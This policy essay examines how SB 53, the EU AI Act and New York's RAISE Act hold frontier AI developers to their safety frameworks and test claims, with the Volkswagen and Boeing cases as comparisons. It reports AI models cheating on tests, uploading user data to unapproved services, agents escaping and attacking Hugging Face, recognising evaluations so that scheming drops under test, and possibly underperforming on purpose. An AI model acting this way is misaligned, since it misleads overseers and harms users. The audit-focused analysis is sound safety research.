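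METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. It based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

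Nobody has shown that OpenAI misdescribed any of this. Its system card disclosed the cheating and estimated how often Sol misbehaves, using real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. In about one task in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to a service the user had not approved. SB 53 is meant to produce this kind of disclosure. But a ban on false statements leaves the company to decide whether one in 400 is low enough for release.

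### Frameworks that promise little

The duty to comply with a framework is only as strict as the framework itself, and SB 53 requires little of that document. AGORA's copy of the law defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Protocols full of qualifiers such as "where appropriate" might well meet that definition.

One of the ten compulsory topics is how the developer decides that it has changed a model enough to owe the public a new transparency report, so the company helps define what triggers its own duty. A dispute from February 2026 shows why that definition matters. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model,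 and the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises fresh evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Asked whether it had published any, Google replied that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run further ones and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and The Midas Project suspects that the updated mode had already been running on that model.

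The most systematic evidence on how much companies promise comes from a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI. They graded only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, because they regard frameworks as formal commitments. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each criterion has a checklist, which they used to score each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked every score for consistency. The team published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

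OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic's 34%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. No company scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. A company that copied the best provision any rival had written on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%, so most companies fell well short of what others had already put in writing.

The percentages need some care. The criteria describe an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. The study also discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third with 24%, to write its framework. More important for testing, a framework earns marks for describing a process, whether or not the process is good. A company could score well on thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model.

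The grades may also overstate the quality of the documents that bind the companies. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls voluntary. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and similar laws. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive, and no published grade covers the compliance framework. Gallagher, a critic, considers the framework much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the framework explains its risk tiers and its approach to mitigation, and that much of it continues what the company already did.

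OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. In the new document, OpenAI makes at least one definite promise, to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September allegation by The Midas Project that OpenAI had not done this for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The models' system cards mention no tiers. They give results under the Preparedness Framework, which the group says has no assessment of loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's escaped agents had just made prominent. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the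 foundation of its approach.

If the reporting is right, OpenAI either broke its framework by not assigning the tiers, or assigned them and left the results out of its transparency reports, where SB 53 required a summary. OpenAI could answer that its evaluations under the older framework do the same job under another name, and a court would then have to decide whether an equivalent assessment counts as compliance. Outsiders can make this allegation only because OpenAI wrote down a number of tiers and a list of dangers that they can look for.

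### Rewriting the promise

A developer that finds a promise inconvenient can also replace it. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented example. Earlier versions set levels of ability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic implied that it would pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that implied commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists the other changes. Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model, and to making a full argument for safety once a model could automate AI research. Both became recommendations to the whole industry instead.

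The threshold for automating research also changed. The old policy had a level for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The new policy's threshold starts at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. A developer that changes a threshold this way can truthfully report that its model has not reached the new one.

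Anthropic defends the rewrite in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one company paused while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports, which explain every three to six months why the company thinks its decisions to train or release models are justified. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they note that an escape clause had always made the old commitments conditional on what competitors did.

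SB 53 would have allowed all these changes, even in a binding framework, as long as the developer published a justification within 30 days. The attorney general could act if the justification were missing, but the law sets no standard for its quality. The text also doesn't settle which version governs during those 30 days. If a company drops a test from its framework on Monday and releases a model on Tuesday, the attorney general would argue that the published version binds until the company replaces it, and the company would argue that it had already modified the framework.

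Even the 30-day rule probably did not apply here, because Anthropic addresses SB 53 in the separate compliance document. The ban on false statements does cover voluntary policies, so Anthropic would risk a penalty if it claimed in one to have safeguards it lacked. But a promise that a company later withdraws was not a false statement unless the company never meant to keep it.

Revision can also strengthen a policy. Anthropic had issued four further versions by 8 July 2026. One, from April, gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of its directors, the power to request outside review of the Risk Reports. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments over time, and complained that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat. SB 53's rule on justifications addresses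 this problem, at least for binding frameworks.

### Why a careful developer may say less

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said in an account that Gallagher quotes that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have meant a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, but a company with fewer scruples or less attentive staff might.

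SB 53 gives companies a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep their commitments vague. If the invented developer promises ten attempts at every question in its biology tests, it breaks the law whenever it makes only nine. If it promises "elicitation appropriate to the risk", it is hard to imagine a test that would put it in breach. Similarly, the attorney general can tell exactly when a company has crossed a threshold set at the specialists' 40%, but a framework that refers to "significant uplift" leaves the company to decide. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, and reply that this is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. The reply is fair, but the liability still gives companies a reason to avoid detail.

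Precision caused trouble for xAI even before the law applied. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. The final version, in August, left them out, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in between, would have exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks. The final version did keep one numerical limit, under which xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. Under SB 53, the release would have been a natural first case. A company is likely to conclude that it should leave such numbers out of its framework.

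The threat of a penalty may drive little of this, because SB 53's $1 million maximum is under 0.2% of any covered company's yearly revenue. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. If a week's delay for better tests cost a company with that revenue 1% of the week's revenue, it would certainly lose nearly $4 million, but it would pay the fine only if somebody noticed, sued and won.

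A small fine gives a company little reason to keep a promise, and equally little reason to avoid making one. A company that words its framework vaguely is probably less afraid of the fine than of the bad publicity, customer questions, or lawsuits under broader laws that a proven breach could bring. In California's action against OpenAI, the attorney general is asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either remedy could cost far more than SB 53's maximum fine.

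### The case that transparency is not enough

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the broadest criticism of this design in November 2025, when some in Washington were treating SB 53 as a model for a national law. ARI called it a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. Apart from the lack of verification, ARI mainly objected that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, and it could drop any commitment by publishing a new policy. Even if a company found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, SB 53 would not require the company to reduce it.

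ARI also objected that federal law is slow to change. It argued that Congress would therefore need to let an agency update the rules, and that officials would need emergency powers. It drew support from the *California Report*, which described how tobacco companies distorted public understanding of evidence they held, and which concluded that transparency needs independent verification. Governor Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

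The claim that a company could comply while doing "essentially nothing" is slightly overstated, because a document with no protocols would probably not meet the statutory definition of a framework. A company can indeed discard its commitments, but it must publish a justification. The most serious objection is that a company need not act on a risk it has found, which is true unless the company has promised safeguards in its own framework. ARI's preferred alternative, the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, is no longer an option.

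Defenders of the law can reply that it does not need a minimum standard, because other pressures raise standards. The framework compliance duty makes companies' voluntary promises binding, so companies can't abandon them "quietly", as Anthropic put it when it published its compliance document. Publication lets journalists and watchdogs check what a company did against what it said. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to call such steps impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies respond to public grading when it affects recruitment or their standing with regulators. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, even sees the lack of prescribed standards as a strength, because the technology changes so fast.

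The part about scrutiny has held up fairly well. Within days of release, outsiders using only public documents spotted the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing tiers for Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, experts again asked whether OpenAI had put in place the protections its framework requires when it uses powerful models widely inside the company.

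But none of these complaints has led to a known penalty, and the first shows the limits of scrutiny. OpenAI's defence depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act independently over long periods. A spokesperson said the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", a finding that the company's internal experts confirmed. Yet *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also said it has no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project could point out that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for independent work, but it could not test the new model's autonomy itself or see the proxy evaluations. Even the state has had trouble getting facts. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and complained in November that the company had still not answered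 its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

There is less evidence that standards rise. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, but SB 53 did not apply until January 2026, so voluntary pledges and the expectation of regulation must explain most of those frameworks. Anthropic's Risk Reports do improve disclosure, and Williams and Freund knew of no other company that explained its release decisions in such a structured way. Anthropic has also committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when they are more effective and cost about the same. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request came a month after OpenAI's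 agents attacked Hugging Face, and that attack is a likelier cause than any comparison with rivals. Asking for a stricter law also does not make OpenAI's own framework stricter.

Comparing companies with each other can also lower standards. Several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read measure risk relative to competitors, which would let all the companies loosen their standards together. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

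The gap between 18% and 54% is also a problem for the defenders. Every provision behind the higher figure was already public in a rival's framework, and earlier rounds of public grading had pointed out what was missing, but most companies had still not copied those provisions. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best available provisions would have earned 75%. If comparison alone were a strong force, it should have worked soonest there, because naming an executive responsible for risk or giving internal auditors a role requires no scientific advance, and other industries have done both for decades.

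These scores don't measure the effect of SB 53, because the researchers graded documents written before it took effect and, for Anthropic, a document the law doesn't cover. Events since then suggest that the law is better at holding companies to definite promises than at getting them to make such promises. Two of the leading companies responded to it by writing a separate document for regulators, and at least one critic finds Anthropic's less substantial than the policy it accompanies. Companies that published a binding framework at the start of 2026 must review it by early 2027, and graders will then have two versions of binding frameworks to compare.

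## What gets past a regulator who reviews the tests?

The European Commission can now reject a weak test, so it can respond to the developer that honestly publishes its 28% score and releases the model anyway. But such a regulator still relies heavily on results the company produced, often on tests the company knew about in advance. Car and aircraft regulators have worked this way for decades, and two of their worst failures led to criminal charges against the companies for deceiving the regulators.

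### The cars that recognised the test

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market, where regulators were tightening the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a pollutant in exhaust fumes. The engineers found they could not meet the limit and still attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the emissions test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

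In the official test, a car drives on rollers, called a dynamometer, and follows a speed pattern that regulators have published. Volkswagen's software checked for that pattern. When it detected a test, it ran the emissions controls in full, and the car met the NOx limit. On the road, it cut the controls back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the limit.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from the 2009 to the 2016 model years, and marketed them as "clean diesel". The cars really were clean in the official test, which was run on rollers, so nobody had to falsify a measurement. A regulator who repeated the test would have got the same result every time.

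Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they refined the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel, since a driver hardly turns the wheel on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in cars it had already sold and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

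The discovery came from testing the cars on the road. In March 2014, West Virginia University published a study, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, which found that certain Volkswagens' NOx readings on the road differed widely from their readings on the official test. California's air regulator, working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency, asked the company why, followed up with increasingly specific questions and tested the cars itself. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees replied with data and presentations that blamed innocent mechanical problems. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, and employees kept deleting files afterward, according to Fox 9's *Volkswagen pleads guilty to evading U.S. pollution rules*.

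Volkswagen later pleaded guilty in Detroit to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*. It agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. A grand jury indicted six executives and employees. One of the civil settlements required Volkswagen to test its vehicles in use, with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

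### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can behave differently under test even if nobody wrote software to make it do so. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the published evidence on how common this ability is. The paper contains no new measurements, and most of its figures come from Anthropic.

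Using natural language autoencoders, a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and in 16% of a test for destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the rate was under 1%. Explicit remarks about being tested are less common. In one test of Claude Opus 4.7's behavior, about 9% of transcripts contained a remark suggesting that the model knew it was in a test. That figure comes from a different test, so it isn't directly comparable with the others, but a reviewer who only searches transcripts for such remarks would probably miss many cases.

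A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, and Anthropic's rates don't show that recognition changed the models' behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, have better evidence. They trained models to take fewer covert actions against their instructions ("scheming"). Covert actions became rarer, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert actions rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning, so some of the apparent improvement came from the models' awareness of the test.

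Vishwarupe and colleagues give the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use a name, the Evaluation Differential (ED), and a definition:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

Here P(test) is the average score for some behaviour when the task looks like a test, and P(use) is the average when a similar task looks like ordinary use. Their worked example concerns a claim that a model schemes in no more than 10% of cases. In the evaluation, it schemes in 5%. Suppose other evidence suggests that the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, so that ED is −0.20. Then:

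P(use) = P(test) − ED = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25

The model passes the test comfortably and far exceeds the limit in use. The same formula applies to Volkswagen's cars. If a car emitted exactly the legal limit on the test rollers and 40 times the limit on the road, its ED would be 1 − 40 = −39 times the limit.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an evaluator can't detect this difference from a single average. If an evaluator mixes test-like and ordinary-looking prompts in equal numbers and reports one score, a model that behaves well on every test-like prompt and on none of the others scores 50%. So does a model that behaves well half the time on both kinds, although the first has an ED of 1 and the second an ED of 0. Using more prompts doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the same 50% more precise. A reviewer would have to ask for separate scores on the two kinds of prompt,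 and a developer that never measured them separately couldn't provide them.

How much test recognition matters depends on the claim. It doesn't weaken the evidence when a model completes a dangerous task. But if a model may have recognised a test, the results are weaker evidence of how often it misbehaves, and misbehaviour claimed to stay below some limit may actually exceed it. Low scores on dangerous abilities are also open to doubt. If a model recognised the invented biology quiz and deliberately answered badly, its 28% score would reflect its willingness to answer correctly as well as its knowledge. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release for reasons like this.

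In one respect, the problem is harder than in the Volkswagen case, where prosecutors had engineers who knew what the software did and documents recording their decisions. An AI developer may not know that its model behaves better under test. It could report the 5% accurately, and under SB 53 it would have a fair claim to the good-faith exemption. The European Commission would have to show negligence to fine it. That may get easier as developers publish more evidence that models recognize tests, because ignoring it will become less reasonable.

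### A road test for AI

If a product can recognise the official test, the obvious response is to measure it somewhere else. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a method for doing this with AI, called TRACE. An auditor first writes down the exact claim, including any limit it refers to. The auditor then prepares two versions of the tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and asks people who don't know which is which to tell them apart. The auditor runs both versions on the same model and removes suspected clues one at a time to see which ones change its behaviour. Finally, the auditor narrows the claim to what the evidence supports.

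An outsider could do most of this with only ordinary access to the model, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. But Vishwarupe and colleagues had applied the method only to published reports, and they describe a full audit of a frontier model as the next priority.

Cars are also easier to check because any car can go on a road, whereas some AI tests have no counterpart in ordinary use. For example, nobody can replay a request for help with a biological weapon under conditions known to be natural, because genuine requests are rare and the people who make them hide their purpose. Here, Vishwarupe and colleagues would have the auditor report the difference as undetermined and treat the developer's claim as weaker until someone produces better evidence.

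If the developer decides what counts as ordinary use, it can choose conditions that make the model look good, and Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that the audit would then become "compliance theatre". If the auditor publishes the clues it looks for, developers can train models to ignore only those clues. Surprise helps with both problems, and the Commission can already stop a developer from logging its evaluators' work and could change its tasks every time. Records of real use are another source of evidence. OpenAI based its estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves on its employees' actual coding work. That is the nearest thing to a road measurement that a developer has published about its own model, though OpenAI chose the sample and did the counting.

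### What the FAA left to Boeing

Airlines in the United States cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved it. This is stricter than anything in the EU's AI Act, which lets a developer release a model without asking first. But the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on its behalf. By 2016, it had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans for the flight controls, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

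Those plans covered new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they made its nose pitch up in sharp turns at high speed, so Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down automatically. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in those turns, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8, and a normal passenger flight would never make one. Boeing then extended the range down to about Mach 0.2, so that MCAS could also act at low speed, including around takeoff and landing. MCAS took its readings from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

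The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after six minutes. The crashes killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how, on the Lion Air aircraft's flight the day before it crashed, MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor and pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it.

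The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in a 2021 audit that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. One reason the auditors gave was that FAA guidance did not adequately address new technology in an existing design, and the MAX descended from an aircraft first certified in 1967. Another was that FAA engineers struggled to combine certifying Boeing's aircraft with supervising Boeing's delegated staff. The auditors also found that the arrangement did not make those staff independent enough. Two of the audit's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule on modified products.

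AI developers modify their products far more often, and may rely on old evaluations when they do, as Google first did with its Deep Think update. A reviewer could also approve a file that is accurate when the developer submits it but out of date a month later, because the developer has added tools or extra training. Unless the Commission runs its own evaluation of the model, it depends on the company's judgement from the start.

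### The fraud charge

Boeing's prosecution concerned the FAA's decision about pilot training, a smaller matter than the crashes might suggest. Before airlines could fly the MAX, one group within the FAA had to decide whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another had to decide how much extra training pilots of the earlier 737 would need. Boeing badly wanted the second group to require only "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" would have required time in a full-flight simulator, making the aircraft more expensive for airlines.

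In June 2015, Boeing told the training group that MCAS could act only in the high-speed turn. Boeing had not yet extended the range. When it did, it told the airworthiness group but not the training group, according to facts Boeing admitted in its 2021 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. The training group provisionally chose Level B training in August 2016. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Boeing admitted that the two then deliberately kept the change from the training group. A jury later acquitted the pilot of fraud.

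This sequence would be hard to punish under a law like SB 53. Boeing's original statement appears to have been accurate, and its wrong was staying silent once the statement was no longer true. SB 53 doesn't expressly require a company to correct an old claim, so the attorney general would have to find a new misleading statement. Federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, a broader offense that covers obstructing a government agency by dishonest means, including concealment.

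Even so, prosecutors never obtained a conviction. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, gives the history. In 2021 the department charged Boeing but agreed to put off the prosecution, and Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. In May 2024 the department said Boeing had breached the deal. One reason, set out in a later agreement between them, was that Boeing had too few controls against giving the FAA false airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement.

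In 2025 the department made a new deal and asked the judge to drop the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, though he said the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe (Reuters, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). An appeals court refused the families' petitions in March 2026 and declined to reconsider in May.

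In both cases, prosecutors punished, or tried to punish, a deception that the regulators' review had missed. Deception fully explains the failure in Volkswagen's case, because without the software its cars would have failed the test and the review would have worked. Boeing's deception explains only the training decision. The airworthiness group knew about the wider speed range, and the FAA certified the aircraft anyway. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond and grossly insufficient oversight, as well as Boeing's lack of openness. Prosecutors can't charge a company with fraud for a bad assumption that both it and its regulator accept, because the assumption is not a false statement.

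The prosecutors did not discover either problem. University researchers found one in road tests, and two crashes revealed the other. Review still helped the case against Volkswagen, because the company gave regulators false answers for 18 months, and those answers became part of the charges. The EU's fines for misleading replies to the Commission would work similarly.

### When the yardstick is wrong

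A review can also fail without deception or delegation if the agreed test is faulty or has become too easy. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the most widely quoted measure of how well models write software. It contains 500 real programming problems, with automated checks of whether a model's solution works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software developers remove bad problems from an earlier collection.

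In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 benchmark problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so an excellent model could lose up to 16 percentage points for reasons unrelated to its ability. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A reviewer who saw a score of 75% could not tell which error was larger. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

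Comparing a model with specialists on the same quiz offers some protection against a wrong answer key, which lowers both scores but may leave the gap between them intact. Leaked questions are worse, because the model, unlike the specialists, may have memorised the answers. Replacement tests need checking too, and OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, in the same year.

FrontierMath shows how quickly a sound threshold can become useless. Epoch AI, a research institute, built this collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the tier's 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

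The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early answers may therefore have been correct but marked wrong. But the correction can't explain most of the rise. Even if the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors, and the best model of 2025 had correctly solved every flawed one, it would have scored only about 47%.

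A 50% threshold set by a regulator in July 2025 would have been ten times the highest score any model had reached. By September 2026 it would have been useless for judging the best models, because a test can't measure how much more a model can do once the model gets nearly everything right. This makes it even harder to meet the EU's demand for protocols that are both standardised and state of the art. A regulator can reduce the problem by giving every accepted test an expiry date, writing new questions for each review and keeping them private. It could also require developers to report when a model comes close to full marks, a sign that the test needs replacing.

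### What strict review costs

Besides letting dangerous products through, a reviewer can make the opposite error and keep a safe product from people who would benefit from it. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to prove that a drug works before they sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that this had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. The law's defenders also have a strong example in thalidomide. Before the law passed, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had held up the drug's approval because the evidence was inadequate, and it turned out to cause severe birth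 defects.

Delay could do more harm in AI because models are replaced quickly. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 Astra, so a six-month review before release could have outlasted the product. It could also have kept a model that finds software flaws from the people trying to fix them. The EU avoids most of this delay by reviewing models that are already on sale, so a dangerous model may be in use while the Commission studies its file.

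A regulator can wrongly block a safe model because the test has too few questions. Suppose the regulator blocks any model whose test fails to rule out the specialists' score of 40%, and a new model's true score is 28%, even under strong elicitation. The regulator would block that model about 55% of the time with a 50-question test and 20% of the time with the 124 questions calculated earlier. To reduce this to 5%, the developer would need about 200 questions, by the same formula with 1.64 in place of 0.84.

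A developer can test a model on 200 quiz questions, but would find it much harder to reach the same precision in a trial where volunteers carry out laboratory work with and without the model's help. With such trials, the regulator has to choose between blocking some safe models and accepting weaker evidence.

Strict review also encourages companies to do well on the test and neglect everything else. Volkswagen is the extreme case, but a company can tune an engine to the published speeds without any illegal software, just as a developer can train a model on questions that resemble the official ones. One response is to write the rule around what the test is meant to achieve. American emissions law sets a fixed test but also prohibits "defeat devices", which weaken the emissions controls in normal driving, so Volkswagen's cars broke the law even though they passed every official test. Similarly,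 under the EU Code of Practice, elicitation should match what the relevant attackers could achieve, but the Code doesn't specify how many attempts that means. Rules like these leave companies less certain about what will satisfy the regulator and give them more reason to argue about it in court.

Finally, approval can mislead the public, who may take it as proof of safety. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House committee concluded that if a compliant model could crash twice in less than five months, the rules themselves were defective. Passengers had no way to know which parts of the aircraft the FAA had examined closely and which it had left to Boeing.

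Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest printing the developer's original claim next to the narrower one that the audit supports, and explaining the difference. For the invented model, "below expert level" might become "scored 28% on a 50-question quiz with one attempt each, which does not rule out expert level". They admit that this helps only if people notice the weaker wording. A company has an incentive to advertise the approval and leave out the restriction, although such an advertisement could itself be a misleading statement under SB 53.

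## What does each approach demand of its enforcers?

An attorney general mainly needs lawyers and the developer's records to bring a false-statement case. A regulator judging whether testing was good enough also needs scientists and engineers who can test a frontier model about as well as its developer can. California's governor has proposed money for a small team of lawyers and analysts, while the EU is still building its own capacity to test models.

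### How a suspect claim comes to light

If the invented developer publishes "below expert level" based on its 28% score and withholds the 46% result, nothing in the claim would make a reader suspicious. An attorney general would probably learn of the problem only from someone inside the company or from an event that contradicted the claim.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing some insiders for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. The tester who ran the stronger test would probably qualify, but the communications officer who cut a cautious paragraph down to "below expert level" probably wouldn't, and neither would a contractor who wrote the questions. The July 2025 version of the bill protected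 contractors too, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a state statute to the authorities, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is such a breach. The communications officer could rely on that law, but the contractor generally could not. An employee who thinks an honestly described test was too weak has little protection under either law, unless the company promised a better one in its framework, or the employee is in SB 53's narrow group and has reason to believe that the company's activities posed a specific danger.

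New York's act has no employee protections of its own. An earlier version banned retaliation against employees who reported serious risks. *New York's RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary (Loring, 2026), still listed the ban after the governor signed the bill. It also listed the yearly audits that the legislature had dropped before passage, so the ban may have been dropped at the same time. Employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law, though that law does cover former employees and independent contractors.

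In the EU, weak testing of a model with systemic risk is itself a breach of the AI Act, so the EU's whistleblower directive covers employees and contractors who report it. The AI Office also has a confidential reporting channel. But most of the leading developers' testers work in the United States or Britain, where the directive would give them little practical protection.

Incident reports are another source. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and within 72 hours in New York. California's report form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. It doesn't cover the developer's tests or its claims about them. An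 incident can still contradict an earlier claim, but by then the harm has usually happened.

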